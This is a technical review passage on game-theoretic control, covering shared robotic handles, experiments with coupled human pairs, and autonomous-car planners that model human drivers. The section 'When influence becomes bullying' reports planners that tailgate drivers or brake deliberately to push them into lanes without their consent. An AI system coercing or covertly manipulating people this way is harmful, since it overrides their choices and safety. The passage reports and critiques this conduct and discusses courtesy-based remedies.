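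If a robot assumes that a person plans further ahead than they do, it can underestimate how much they care about accuracy. Suppose both players in the scalar game plan T seconds ahead and ignore everything after that. Their equilibrium gains are then tanh(3T), which is 0.995 for one second, 0.91 for half a second and 0.54 for a fifth of a second. A robot that saw a gain of 0.54 and assumed an unlimited horizon would estimate the person's weight on error at about 0.87, when it is really 3.

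In Hafs and colleagues' experiments, the interaction remained stable for every participant and the controller reduced their effort. The robot also identified differences in how individuals controlled their movements. These differences remained consistent over time, and the researchers suggest using them as markers of a person's motor control. A single setting for the amount of assistance changed how people behaved, which could be useful in physical training.

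The model's predictions of participants' turning force were off by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, mostly because the model underestimated it. Hafs and colleagues think this is probably because the model leaves out the noise in people's senses and muscles, which creates extra errors that people have to correct. They still regard their results as compelling evidence that people control their movements in a "game theory like manner", because participants adapted skilfully to the robot's behaviour. This adaptation shows that people take the robot's strategy into account. It is weaker evidence that they play a best response, since someone who simply pushed harder whenever the error grew would also adapt to the robot. Hafs and colleagues accept that people may use a very different method from the controller's algorithm.

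### Planning for a range of gains

A single wrong estimate may do little harm. If the robot in the scalar game thinks the person's gain is 2 when it is 0.5, its own cost rises from 1.30 to 1.49. But if the person is confused and pushes away from the target with a gain of −1, the robot's gain of 0.65 is too small to counteract the push, and the error grows without limit.

Bianchin, Lefringhausen and colleagues (2025), in *A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts*, therefore keep every human strategy that the measurements have not ruled out. Suppose the robot pushes with a force of −1 at x = 1 and the handle's velocity is −2. If unmodelled disturbances can change the velocity by at most 0.5 in either direction, the person's gain must be between 0.5 and 1.5. Later, at x = 2, the robot pushes with −2 and the velocity is −3.6, so the robot narrows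 the range to between 0.55 and 1.05.

The robot then looks for a strategy that performs well and keeps the motion stable for every gain still in the set. It needs to check only the extreme gains, which are the two ends of the range in the scalar game and the corners of a many-sided shape in larger problems. Bianchin and colleagues prove that stability at all the corners guarantees stability for every gain in between.

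The guarantee depends on the limit set for disturbances, which must also cover any changes the person makes while adapting. If the designer sets the limit too low, the robot may rule out the person's real strategy. If it is too high, the set of possible strategies stays large and the robot has to be cautious. Bianchin and colleagues have tested the method only in simulation. The method doesn't assign probabilities to the strategies in the set, so the robot cannot distinguish a likely strategy from a barely possible one. Some of the traffic planners described later do assign probabilities, but to the other players' cost functions.

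### Reaching the person's optimum without inferring the cost

Estimating a person's cost function remains difficult. In *Game-Theoretic Interaction Control for Assistive Exoskeletons*, Hafs, Verdel and colleagues (2025) say that the need to estimate it continuously is the main obstacle to game-based control of an exoskeleton, a wearable robot. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) avoid this problem in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*. Their machine plays an assistance game using only a guess at the best pair of actions, with no belief about the shared cost function.

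The person chooses a number h and the machine chooses m. In the experiments, the cost was ½h² + ½m², so the best choice was zero for both. Suppose the machine's current guess is h = 0 and m = 0.6. Each round has two trials:

1. The machine holds m at 0.6. The person does best to choose h = 0, and the machine records this as its new guess for h.
2. The machine links its action to the person's, so that m = h + 0.6. The person can now lower m by lowering h. The cost is smallest at h = −0.3, which makes m = 0.3, and the machine takes 0.3 as its new guess for m.

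The guess is 0.15 after the next round and below 0.001 after ten rounds. The second trial works because the person temporarily controls the machine's action. They move it in the direction they prefer, and the machine starts the next round from there.

Isa and colleagues tested this online with 80 people, who used a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible. The circle's radius showed the current cost. From all eight starting points, the machine's guess quickly approached the best pair of actions, and the results closely matched simulations of people who always play their best response. Three more groups of 20 played versions in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers, and the guesses converged in those versions too.

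These versions take longer because they need a trial for each pairing of a human number with a machine number, plus one with no link. With two numbers each, a round has five 25-second trials, so ten rounds take about 21 minutes. The method also finds a fixed pair of actions, but a partner in a reaching task needs a rule for responding to every error during the movement.

The circle gave participants a clear goal and constant feedback, which people seldom have when they move a real object. Isa and colleagues acknowledge that prescribing the cost is a key limitation. They suggest testing the method on assisted walking, where people are known to minimise the energy they use, which researchers can measure from their breathing.

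## Two people joined by a spring: whether coupled partners reach an equilibrium

The controllers in the previous section treat a person's push on the handle as a best response to the robot's. Researchers have examined this assumption in pairs of people who push and pull on each other through robotic handles.

These experiments can support three different claims. The first is that the pair ends up near a Nash equilibrium. The second is that each person has an internal model of the partner, meaning a prediction of what the partner will do or wants to do. The third is that each person cares about the partner's cost and will put in effort to reduce it. A pair can reach an equilibrium even if the second and third claims are false.

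### A prisoner's dilemma made of springs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each decide whether to accuse the other. If neither does, both get 3 years in prison. If both do, they get 7 years each. If only one does, the accuser goes free and the other gets 10 years. Accusing is the best response to either choice, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to accuse, or "defect", even though both would be better off cooperating.

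*Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) replaced the prison sentences in the prisoner's dilemma with forces. Two people sat side by side, and each pushed a handle forward to a target bar 15 cm wide, which they could touch at any point. One end of the bar stood for cooperation and the other for defection, though the players didn't know this. A simulated spring held each handle back, and its stiffness depended on both players' sideways positions.

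Let x₁ and x₂ be how far each player has moved towards defection, from 0 to 1. The stiffness of player 1's spring is then proportional to

3 − 3x₁ + 7x₂.

Moving fully to defection takes 3 units off a player's own spring and adds 7 to the partner's, whatever the partner does. Someone who drifts towards the side that feels easier will therefore reach the Nash equilibrium without knowing that there is a partner. A person who holds both handles feels both springs, which add up to 6 + 4x₁ + 4x₂, so drifting towards what feels easier leads to cooperation.

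Eight pairs and eight individuals using both hands played 20 sets of 40 trials. The computer reassigned the ends of the bars at random before each set. Players started at chance, but by the end of a set all eight pairs strongly tended towards mutual defection and all eight individuals towards cooperation.

In a second game, two players moved a virtual mass to a target, and each could see only one of its two coordinates. Total effort is lowest when both pull along the diagonal. At the Nash equilibrium, each pulls only in the direction they can see and has to move the handle 41% farther. Pairs again tended towards the Nash equilibrium and individuals towards the diagonal, though both varied a lot.

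Braun and colleagues point out that players in these games don't need to know what their partner is doing, because the equilibrium strategy also limits their own worst outcome. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* also attributes such equilibria to a simple form of trial-and-error learning. The experiment is therefore good evidence of equilibrium behaviour, but it doesn't show whether players model their partners. Nor does it show that they are indifferent to their partners, because they couldn't feel the partner's spring and didn't know they were making it stiffer. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where people know the payoffs, they cooperate almost half the time.

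### Different routes to the same place

A partner model is useful when a player's best movement depends on where the partner is going. Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019), in *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, gave two people the same start and end points, 10 cm apart, but told each to pass through a different point on the way. Neither could see the other's via-point. A virtual spring pulled their hands together with a force of 1.5 newtons for every centimetre between them, and both had to keep this force low.

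The researchers calculated two solutions. At the Nash equilibrium, the players follow nearly the same path through both via-points, at about the same time and with little force between them. In the "no-partner" solution, each player treats the other's force as noise, so each leads at their own via-point and the spring drags them towards their partner's. To tell these solutions apart, the researchers measured who was pulling whom in the 300 milliseconds before each via-point.

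Fifteen pairs, five in each group, trained for 120 movements.

| What players could sense about the partner | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Force through the handle | Closest to the no-partner solution, with players taking turns to lead |
| The same force, also shown as an arrow on screen | In between |
| Force, plus the partner's cursor on screen | Closest to the Nash equilibrium, with little sign of a leader |

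All groups improved, and players who could see their partner's cursor learned fastest. The difference in leadership was statistically significant only at the second via-point, and Chackochan and Sanguineti urge caution because the groups were small.

These results suggest that players predicted the partner's movements when they had good enough information, but they may not have known the partner's goal. When the researchers asked afterwards what the partner had been doing, the players gave no consistent answer. Chackochan and Sanguineti reproduced the main results with *fictitious play*, in which each player estimates the partner's forces from the previous trial and plans a best response to them. This resembles the handle game in the previous section, where two players reached the equilibrium by taking turns to adopt best responses. The experiment can't show whether players cared about each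 other's costs, because the cooperative and self-interested solutions look the same in this task.

Reaching an equilibrium is harder when there are two equally good ones. De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues (2024), in *Computational joint action*, placed one via-point directly above the other, so that neither order of visiting them was shorter. In 18 new pairs, only 16 of the 36 players learned to pass close to their partner's via-point. Showing the force on screen made no significant difference. Some pairs ignored each other throughout, although this took more effort. Others kept switching between the two orders without agreeing on one.

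Fictitious play can produce such a cycle. Suppose both players go to their own via-point first. Each notices the other's choice and goes to the partner's via-point first on the next trial, so they are again on opposite routes. They need a convention, like the person with the red and blue buttons in the cooking section, and better information about the last movement won't give them one. The players who learned seem to have updated their predictions more readily from what they had just felt.

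### Feeling where the other person wants to go

In other tasks, people may infer a partner's goal as well as the partner's movements. Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017), in *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements*, studied pairs who tracked the same randomly moving target on separate screens. In half of the one-minute trials, a virtual elastic band connected their hands. Each person tracked the target better when connected, even to a less skilled partner.

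The researchers compared this result with four models:

| Model | What a connected person follows | Who should improve |
|---|---|---|
| No computation | The target, as if alone | Only the worse partner |
| Follow the better | The partner's hand when it is nearer the target, otherwise the target | Neither |
| Multi-sensory integration | A weighted average of the target and the partner's hand | Neither |
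| Interpersonal goal integration | A weighted average of where both partners think the target is | Both |

Only the last model predicts that both partners improve. In this model, a person works out the partner's hand position from the pull of the band, assumes that the partner tracks the target in a similar way, and infers where the partner thinks the target is. Even a poor estimate from the partner is useful if the person weights it correctly. If two independent estimates are equally accurate, averaging them reduces the typical error by 29%. If the partner's errors are twice as large, the best weighted average still reduces the person's own error by 11%.

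This is stronger evidence of a partner model than the via-point task provides, but the case is easier because both partners had the same target, so each could use their own task as a guide to the other's. The result also doesn't show whether people care about their partner, since using the partner's estimate improves a person's own score.

### Correcting an error for someone else

Testing for concern requires a situation in which helping the partner takes effort and brings no reward. Sullivan, Buggeln and colleagues (2026) created one in *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions* by having two people control a single cursor that stayed midway between their hands. Each person had their own target, either 1.05 cm or 20 cm wide, and could see their partner's. The researchers told participants that only their own target counted.

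On some trials, the cursor suddenly jumped 3 cm sideways, far enough to miss a narrow target but not a wide one. One person acting alone would have to move their hand 6 cm to bring the cursor back. To measure the first reaction, the researchers sometimes confined both partners' hands to a straight channel and recorded how hard each person pushed against its side. They focused on the period 180 to 230 milliseconds after the jump, which is too early for a voluntary response.

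They compared four models in which a person minimises J₁ + αJ₂, where J₁ is the person's own cost in error and effort, J₂ is the partner's, and α is the weight on J₂. A simplified version with a single correction shows how the predictions differ. Suppose the cost of an error is 30 times its square for a narrow target and zero for a wide one, and the cost of effort is the square of the person's own correction. The table gives the share of the jump that a person would try to correct.

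| Model of the person | Both targets wide | Only partner's narrow | Only own narrow | Both narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the partner (α = 0) | 0% | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| Predicts the partner, own cost only (α = 0) | 0% | 0% | 97% | 49% |
| Predicts the partner, equal weights (α = 1) | 0% | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Predicts the partner, half weight on partner's cost (α = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 65% | 49% |

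A person who is concerned for the partner corrects even when only the partner's target is narrow. If the person predicts the partner's actions, they correct less when both targets are narrow than when only their own is, because they leave part of the correction to the partner.

Both effects appeared in the first experiment, with 24 pairs, and the last model fitted best. In the second experiment, with another 24 pairs, the targets jumped instead of the cursor. People again corrected for their partner's benefit in the earliest period, but the sign of prediction appeared only after 230 milliseconds, so only the first experiment provides evidence for involuntary prediction.

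Sullivan and colleagues still consider the last model the best match for the second experiment, but they didn't test a model of a person who cares about the partner without predicting what the partner will do. In the simplified game, such a person with α = 0.1 would correct 75% of the jump if only the partner's target were narrow, and 97% if their own target were narrow, however wide the partner's was. The earliest responses in the second experiment follow the same order.

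In the published reviews, one reviewer suggested that people might have learned how strongly to push in each condition, without any model of the partner. Sullivan and colleagues replied that this wouldn't explain why people with a wide target respond to the partner's narrow one. But such learning could explain the smaller correction when both targets are narrow, which is the main evidence of prediction.

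The same reviewer asked whether people were reacting to any narrow target. Sullivan and colleagues replied that people reacted more strongly when the narrow target was their own. They acknowledged that nobody knows how a person acting alone would respond to seeing both targets, so a weak reaction to any narrow target could still look like concern for the partner. The reviewer also worried that ten test jumps in each direction per condition were too few, but the first and second halves of the trials showed the same pattern. The reviewers were satisfied after the revisions, and the journal's editors called the behavioural findings convincing.

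### A robot at the other end

Takagi and colleagues tested whether their result applies to robots by programming one to estimate a person's target as their model describes. Twelve people tracked the target better when connected to the robot, whether it tracked better than, as well as or worse than the average person. The improvement was similar to that with human partners. A robot can therefore help in this way if it shares the person's target and behaves much like a person.

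People who had practised with a human or robot partner also did better alone afterwards than people who had only practised alone. This benefit is less certain. Sullivan and colleagues note in their reply to the reviewers that a 2020 study by Beckers and colleagues conflicts with the earlier experiment that supplied Takagi and colleagues' data on human pairs.

A robot that adapts quickly may be harder to predict than a human partner. Fictitious play works well only if the partner's strategy is fairly stable, but many of the controllers in the previous section keep changing the robot's gain as they learn about the person. None of the experiments with human pairs shows how quickly a robot can change its gain before people can no longer predict it.

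Concern for the partner is the least safe finding to apply to human-robot pairs, because Sullivan and colleagues studied only human pairs, and one of their reviewers lists human-AI interaction as a question for future work. A wrong assumption about this concern would also distort what a robot infers about the person. Suppose the person in the handle game gives the robot's cost half the weight of their own. If the robot's gain is 1, the person's best gain rises from 1 to 1.45. A robot that assumes the person is self-interested will infer that their weight on error is 5, when it is 3. If the person then stops caring how hard the robot works, their gain falls to 1, but the robot still expects 1.45.

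## Merging in traffic: partly conflicting goals and unknown objectives

A merge in traffic is a general-sum game. Suppose a self-driving car wants to merge in front of a human driver, and each can go or yield. Each cell gives the car's payoff, then the driver's.

| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Car yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, neither player chooses at random. Either the car goes and the driver yields, or the driver goes and the car yields. Each player prefers to be the one who goes, and neither can work out from the table which equilibrium to expect. In a third equilibrium, each goes with probability 3/14, or about 21%. This is worse for both, because they both wait 62% of the time and crash almost 5% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.21 each.

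A player who can commit first has an advantage. If the car is clearly going, the driver gets 1 by yielding and −10 by going, so the driver yields and the car gets 3. If the driver commits first, the car gets only 1. Committing first therefore helps the leader but leaves the other player worse off, whereas in the first section the person was no worse off when the robot committed to handing over the kitchen knife.

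Committing is dangerous if the driver may not respond. Suppose that with probability p the driver will go whatever the car does, and that otherwise the driver will go only if the car yields. Going is then worth −10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 13p to the car. Yielding is worth 1, because the driver then goes in either case. The car should therefore go only if p is below 2/13, or about 15%.

This threshold depends on how the driver reacts to the car. If the more accommodating driver would wait even for a car that yields, yielding is worth only p, and the threshold rises to 3/14. A car that forecasts that the driver will probably wait, without considering how the driver would react to it, uses the higher threshold. At p = 0.18, it would go, with an expected value of 0.66, although yielding would earn 1 if the driver reacts.

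### From one choice to several seconds of driving

A real merge takes several seconds, so the car can edge forward, watch the driver and still brake. Watching first can raise the car's expected payoff. At p = 0.3, going at once is worth −0.9 and yielding is worth 1. If the car could safely find out which kind of driver it faced before choosing, its expected payoff would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4.

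*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) models encounters like merging as a dynamic game with feedback information, so each player can react to the other's latest action. The state x describes the position and motion of both vehicles, and the actions are steering and acceleration. Each player has its own rewards for progress, safety and being in a preferred lane.

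### Planning through the driver's response

An influential earlier method gave the car the leader's role for the whole manoeuvre. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, objected that cars which forecast other drivers' paths and keep out of the way tend to be defensive and hard to read. Their car instead predicts that the driver will respond to a plan u_R with the actions

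u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H),

and chooses the plan that maximises its own reward, R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)). The driver's reward function R_H comes from inverse reinforcement learning, with the driver modelled as Boltzmann-rational. In the merge table, this car works out that the driver will yield if it goes, so it goes.

To improve a plan, the car calculates how a small change would affect its reward:

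dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R).

The first term is the direct effect, and the second, which Fisac and colleagues call the influence term, is the effect through the driver's response. Suppose that moving over a metre sooner loses the car 2 points if the driver holds their speed, but also makes the driver brake, which gains the car 3 points. The car gains 1 point overall by moving over, but it would stay back if it left out the influence term.

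This calculation produced several recognisable driving tactics that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. The user study by Sadigh and colleagues suggests that the car could change people's behaviour as planned.

The same group also built cars that act to learn about a driver. The car's reward for a step, as Sadigh and colleagues write it, is

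H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ × r_goal,

where b is the car's belief about the driver, H is its entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and λ is the weight on reaching the goal. If nudging towards the next lane changes the belief that a driver is attentive from 50% to 90%, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the nudge earns 0.53 for information. Unlike the score that Ghose and colleagues used in the kitchen, this reward shrinks as the car becomes surer.

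### A long view and a short one

Fisac and colleagues object that planning around the driver's predicted response treats the driver as a pure follower who already knows the car's plan, a weakness of Stackelberg planners noted in the first section. In their game, the driver responds only to the car's current action, and both players choose again at the next step.

The full game takes too long to solve in a moving car, so they split the planner into two layers:

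- The *strategic* layer looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps. It reduces the eight numbers that describe the two vehicles to three or four, such as the distance and the difference in speed between them. Working backwards from the last step, it finds the car's best action in each state, given a Boltzmann-rational driver. The larger version stores values for 226,800 states, calculated in advance.
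- The *tactical* layer plans the next half-second with a realistic model of how the vehicles move. It maximises the reward over that time plus the strategic value of the state in which the plan ends.

The researchers compared this planner with the tactical layer alone on a simulated two-lane highway.

| Manoeuvre | Tactical layer alone | Both layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Merge from ahead of the driver** | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
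| **Merge from behind the driver** | Passes but never merges | Passes and merges |
| **Overtake in the same lane** | Speeds up, then brakes and stays behind | Overtakes |

Longer foresight alone does not explain the difference. When the researchers let the tactical layer plan two seconds ahead from several starting guesses, it was too slow for real-time use and still failed to overtake. It assumed that the driver knew its plan and would make room. Behind a driver who kept a constant speed of 24 metres per second, it had to brake abruptly because it predicted at every step that the driver would speed up.

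Adding the influence term worsened the results in some tests. In the merge from behind, the two-layer car cut in before it passed the driver, and the two cars collided. The researchers therefore left the term out of their main planner.

The car's choice also depended on the assumed reliability of the driver. With β = 1 the car overtook, but with β below 0.3 it stayed behind, since an unpredictable driver makes a collision more likely. The merge table shows a similar pattern, although its numbers are on a different scale. If the car goes, a driver with β = 0.1 would insist 25% of the time, so the car should yield. With β = 0.3 the driver would insist 4% of the time, so the car should go.

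These results come from simulations with only two vehicles, in which the simulated driver could accurately predict what the car would do in the next half-second. The computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Adding a second driver, described on the same grid, would raise the number of states from 226,800 to over four billion. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, reduce the computation by using a graph of who affects whom to select a few road users as players. In their simulated intersection, this method needed much less computation than a game with everyone and caused less unnecessary waiting than the common approach of playing a separate game with each road user.

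### When influence becomes bullying

In the overtaking test, the more detailed version of Fisac and colleagues' planner first tailgated the driver to pressure them into changing lanes, and changed lanes itself only if that failed. The researchers had given the car a target speed above the driver's and a reward for being ahead. They argue that solving a game does not in itself make a car aggressive, because the designer chooses the reward and can make it account for other people's comfort and safety.

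*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that cars were becoming more aggressive as their planners drew more on game theory, and proposes making courtesy part of the car's objective. In the merge table, a simple form of courtesy would be for the car to add half of the driver's payoff to its own. Going is then worth 3.5 − 18.5p and yielding is worth 2.5, so the car goes only if p is below 5.4%, down from 15%. If the car gave the driver's payoff full weight, it would never gain by going first.

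*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that a car that optimises its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" human drivers. The aim in that paper is to arrange traffic so that a road carries more vehicles. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car finds out how fast the driver behind wants to go. If the driver wants to go fast, the car approaches a gap in the next lane and brakes, so that the driver moves into the gap. This may help traffic, but the driver has not agreed to it and may not know that the braking was deliberate.

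*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* defends the approach on the grounds that people also nudge into lanes to make others slow down, and that the aim is safer traffic. But two human drivers who meet often in the merge game might each go first half the time and average a payoff of 2. A car that always commits first gets 3 every time and leaves the human driver with 1. Thousands of cars with the same software could put everyone else at a permanent disadvantage.

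If a car always yielded, drivers who recognised it would have no reason to let it in. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a car that responds to the other driver according to familiar social norms. Its design is based on data about how people behave at intersections when it is unclear who should yield. In a virtual-reality driving simulator, people had better experiences with this car than with cars that always or never yielded. This result does not show whether drivers would learn to exploit the car.

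### Working out objectives from an encounter

Planners like these require the driver's reward function. On the road, an autonomous car can infer it only from the driver's motion, which is partly a reaction to other vehicles.

Suppose two cars meet on a wide gravel track, and passing comfortably would require them to move aside by 4 metres between them. The drivers move a and b metres. The first driver's cost is

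a² + w × (4 − a − b)²,

where w is the driver's weight on the missing space. The second driver's cost has the same form, with b² in place of a². The first driver's best response satisfies a = w(4 − a − b). If both move 1 metre, then 1 = 2w, so w is 0.5 for each.

An observer might instead fit the first driver alone, as though that driver expected the other car to stay put. The equation would then be 1 = 3w, giving w = 0.33. This observer would predict that the driver will move 1 metre for a car that does stay put, but the driver would actually move 1.33 metres.

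Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, solve this kind of inverse game for whole trajectories. Each driver's cost has five terms, which penalise ending far from the goal, being close to others, speed, turning and acceleration. The unknown θ contains the weights on these terms for every driver. Given noisy observations y, the method looks for the weights θ, path x and actions u that

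maximise p(y | x, u), subject to (x, u) being a Nash equilibrium of the game with weights θ.

The program enforces the equilibrium of this open-loop game through first-order conditions, which require that no small change in a driver's own actions would lower that driver's cost. It therefore searches only for local equilibria, and the result can depend on the starting guess.

The existing method used for comparison works in two stages. It first estimates the path from the observations, then holds that path fixed and finds the weights that come closest to satisfying the first-order conditions, in effect fitting each driver separately. Both methods recover the weights when every position and action is observed perfectly. When observations are noisy, any error in the two-stage method's estimated path carries over into the weights. The joint method can correct the path while estimating the weights,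 because it allows only paths that could be an equilibrium.

The test used a simulated encounter between two cars, with 40 sets of observations at each of 22 noise levels. The table shows how often the estimated weights were unusable because the researchers could not solve the resulting game.

| What the method could observe | Drivers fitted separately | Drivers fitted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| **Position, heading and speed** | 104 of 880 (12%) | 0 of 880 |
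| **Position and heading only** | 218 of 880 (25%) | 0 of 880 |

The joint method also recovered the weights and paths more accurately when there was noise, both here and in a game with five cars on a highway.

Peters and colleagues showed in their later paper that joint fitting can be used during an encounter. In one example, a driver turns left early to avoid another car further along. The two-stage method assumes that the game ends with the last observation, so it can explain the turn only by an extreme dislike of being near other cars, and it predicts that the two cars will quickly drive apart. The joint method also models the time after the last observation and finds a modest weight on distance. From the first 5 of the 25 time steps, it predicted the next 10 better than the two-stage method did from the first 15. The two-stage method was faster because its second stage is an easier optimisation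 problem.

The simulated drivers in these tests were playing an equilibrium, with cost functions built from the same five terms. The results show that the method can recover such cost functions, but not that real drivers have them. The next section looks at whether road users play Nash equilibria at all.

### Different costs, the same motion

Even perfect observations may not reveal a driver's costs. Multiplying every weight in a driver's cost function by ten does not change the best path, and multiplying every payoff in the merge table by ten leaves the threshold at 2/13. Peters and colleagues therefore compare the true and estimated weights only by their proportions. Scale does affect the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational driver, but multiplying the payoffs by ten and dividing β by ten leaves that behaviour unchanged.

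Differences in scale are harmless for predicting someone who optimises exactly. Other ambiguities are not. Suppose the observer on the gravel track doesn't know how much space the driver wants. If both cars move aside by 1 metre, all three of these drivers fit:

| Space the driver wants | w | Moves aside if the other car moves 1 m | Moves aside if the other car stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 | 1 m | 1.5 m |
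| 4 m | 0.5 | 1 m | 1.33 m |
| 6 m | 0.25 | 1 m | 1.2 m |

When two objectives would lead a driver to behave the same way, an observer can tell them apart only if the other car does something different. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* describes this problem with speed. If an autonomous car never changes how it drives, it will infer that the driver following it wants to go at exactly its speed, although that driver may be stuck behind it.

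Günther, Thömmes and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Linear—Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, work out when scale is the only ambiguity. They study games with linear motion and quadratic costs, like those of the shared handle, but with random disturbances. The equilibrium conditions for one player become

Mθ = 0,

where θ lists the p unknown numbers in the player's cost function and M comes from the observed motion. If θ is a solution, so is any multiple of it. The costs are unique apart from this scale if M has rank p − 1, which means that the observations supply p − 1 independent equations.

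This is possible only if a player's controls act directly and independently on every part of the state. A driver who controls acceleration does not meet this condition, because acceleration changes the car's speed directly but its position only through the speed. The uniqueness result therefore doesn't cover even a simple model of a car on a straight road. In Günther and colleagues' example, which allows direct control of both parts of the state, 20 simulated runs sampled at 20 moments were enough to reproduce the average path to within 0.2% and the average control inputs to within about 6%.

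### One estimate or a belief

The inverse-game methods above return a single best set of weights. A car that relies on them may therefore act on the most probable answer when a mistake would be serious, which is the risk described in the first section.

Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, keep a probability distribution over the weights and update it as fast as a controller runs. They use the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation from the cooking game, which anyone at an equilibrium should satisfy. They write the player's costs and future value as weighted sums of known functions, so that each new measurement gives an equation of the form

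y = ΦW + noise.

W contains the unknown weights, and y and Φ come from the observed state, its rate of change and the players' actions. One weight stays fixed to remove the ambiguity of scale. The belief about W is a normal distribution with mean m and covariance S. After each measurement, the new mean is

m + K(y − Φm), with K = SΦᵀ(ΦSΦᵀ + Σ)⁻¹,

where Σ is the covariance of the noise. The *gain* K determines how far the mean moves towards the new evidence.

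For a single weight, suppose the mean is 2, the variance is 1, the noise variance is 1, and Φ is 1. A measurement of 3 gives a gain of 0.5, so the mean rises to 2.5 and the variance falls to 0.5. A second measurement of 3 has a gain of 1/3 and raises the mean to 2.67. If Φ is zero, the gain is zero and the belief stays the same. This could happen for a weight on closeness while the other car is far away. Each update uses only the latest measurement and the current belief, so the program does not have to store the history.

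To forecast what a player will do, the program draws many sets of weights from the belief, simulates the motion for each, and finds the narrowest band that contains all the simulated paths. Bianchin and colleagues prove how many simulations a reliable band requires. For the upper and lower limits of one quantity at one moment, 46 simulations give 95% confidence that at most 10% of forecasts drawn from the belief fall outside them. Longer forecasts with more quantities need more simulations.

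This guarantee applies to the belief, so the driver's real path can leave the band more often if the functions cannot describe the driver's costs or the driver isn't playing an equilibrium. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it could not represent the car in the first section that might go straight or turn left. Jain and colleagues used a belief with two peaks for that car. The method assumes that the weights stay constant during an encounter. It was tested on shared control, where a computer can measure both players' inputs, but a car in traffic would have to estimate the other driver's inputs.

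### When drivers misjudge each other

Inverse game methods usually assume that the players know each other's objectives and only the observer is uncertain, but drivers who have just met don't know each other's objectives. Suppose both drivers in the merge game yield because each thinks the other will insist on going. This is not an equilibrium of the real game, so an observer who assumes the drivers know each other's objectives has to change the payoffs to explain it, and would naturally conclude that neither wants to go.

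*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) infers both what each driver wants and what each driver thinks the others want. In the model, each driver solves an imagined game based on their own objective and their guesses about everyone else's, then carries out their own part of the solution. The observer looks for the objectives and guesses that best explain the drivers' combined motion. For two drivers, the observer must estimate four sets of parameters instead of two, and for five drivers, 25 instead of five.

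On the gravel track, suppose both drivers have a w of 0.5, but each thinks the other's is 2. Each expects the other car to move 2.29 metres, and so moves only 0.57 metres. From these movements, an ordinary inverse game infers a w of 0.2 for both drivers. It mistakes their overreliance on each other for a lack of concern about space. If one of the drivers later met a car that clearly stayed put, that driver would move 1.33 metres, while the ordinary method would predict 0.67.

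Khan and colleagues simulated a lane change involving two cars 64 times, varying how accurate the drivers' beliefs were. When the beliefs were correct, the lane change succeeded. Moderate errors sometimes led to aggressive manoeuvres, and large ones often led to deadlock, with each car waiting for the other.

In one run, the cars were deadlocked at first, but the deadlock then resolved. The new method initially inferred that each driver thought the other was aiming for the middle of the road, which explained the deadlock but was wrong. Once one car began to change lanes, the method quickly inferred its driver's true belief about the other driver. It never fully recovered the second driver's belief, because that belief no longer affected how anyone drove after the cars had separated.

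The early mistake reflects a general difficulty with the fitting problem, which Khan and colleagues prove is non-convex. A search that only moves toward lower error can therefore stop at a wrong answer. In their proof, two sets of parameters have errors of 0.061 and 0.603, and their midpoint has an error of 0.404, more than the average of the two. The method also returns a single answer without weighing competing explanations, which the researchers name as an open challenge. Each simulated driver assumes that everyone shares their view of the game, so no driver suspects that another may have misread them.

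### Whose job it is to avoid the crash

A safety rule such as keeping two cars apart applies to both drivers, but doesn't determine which of them should act. Suppose the two cars on the track must move aside by at least 2 metres in total, and each driver cares only about moving as little as possible. If one moves 0.5 metres, the other has to move 1.5, and if one moves 2, the other can stay put. Every split that adds up to 2 metres is a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, so called because each player's choice limits what the other is allowed to do.

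Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, pick one of these equilibria with a parameter α. Each constraint has a multiplier that measures how strongly it affects the solution. The usual method gives both players the same multiplier σ. Pustilnik and Borrelli instead give the person ασ and the robot (1 − α)σ. On the track, the person then moves 2α metres and the robot 2(1 − α) metres. With α = 0.5, each moves 1 metre. With α = 0.05, the person moves 0.1 metres and the robot 1.9.

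The division matters most when the person doesn't do their part. If the person stays put, a robot with α = 0.5 leaves the cars 1 metre short, while one with α = 0.05 leaves them 0.1 metres short.

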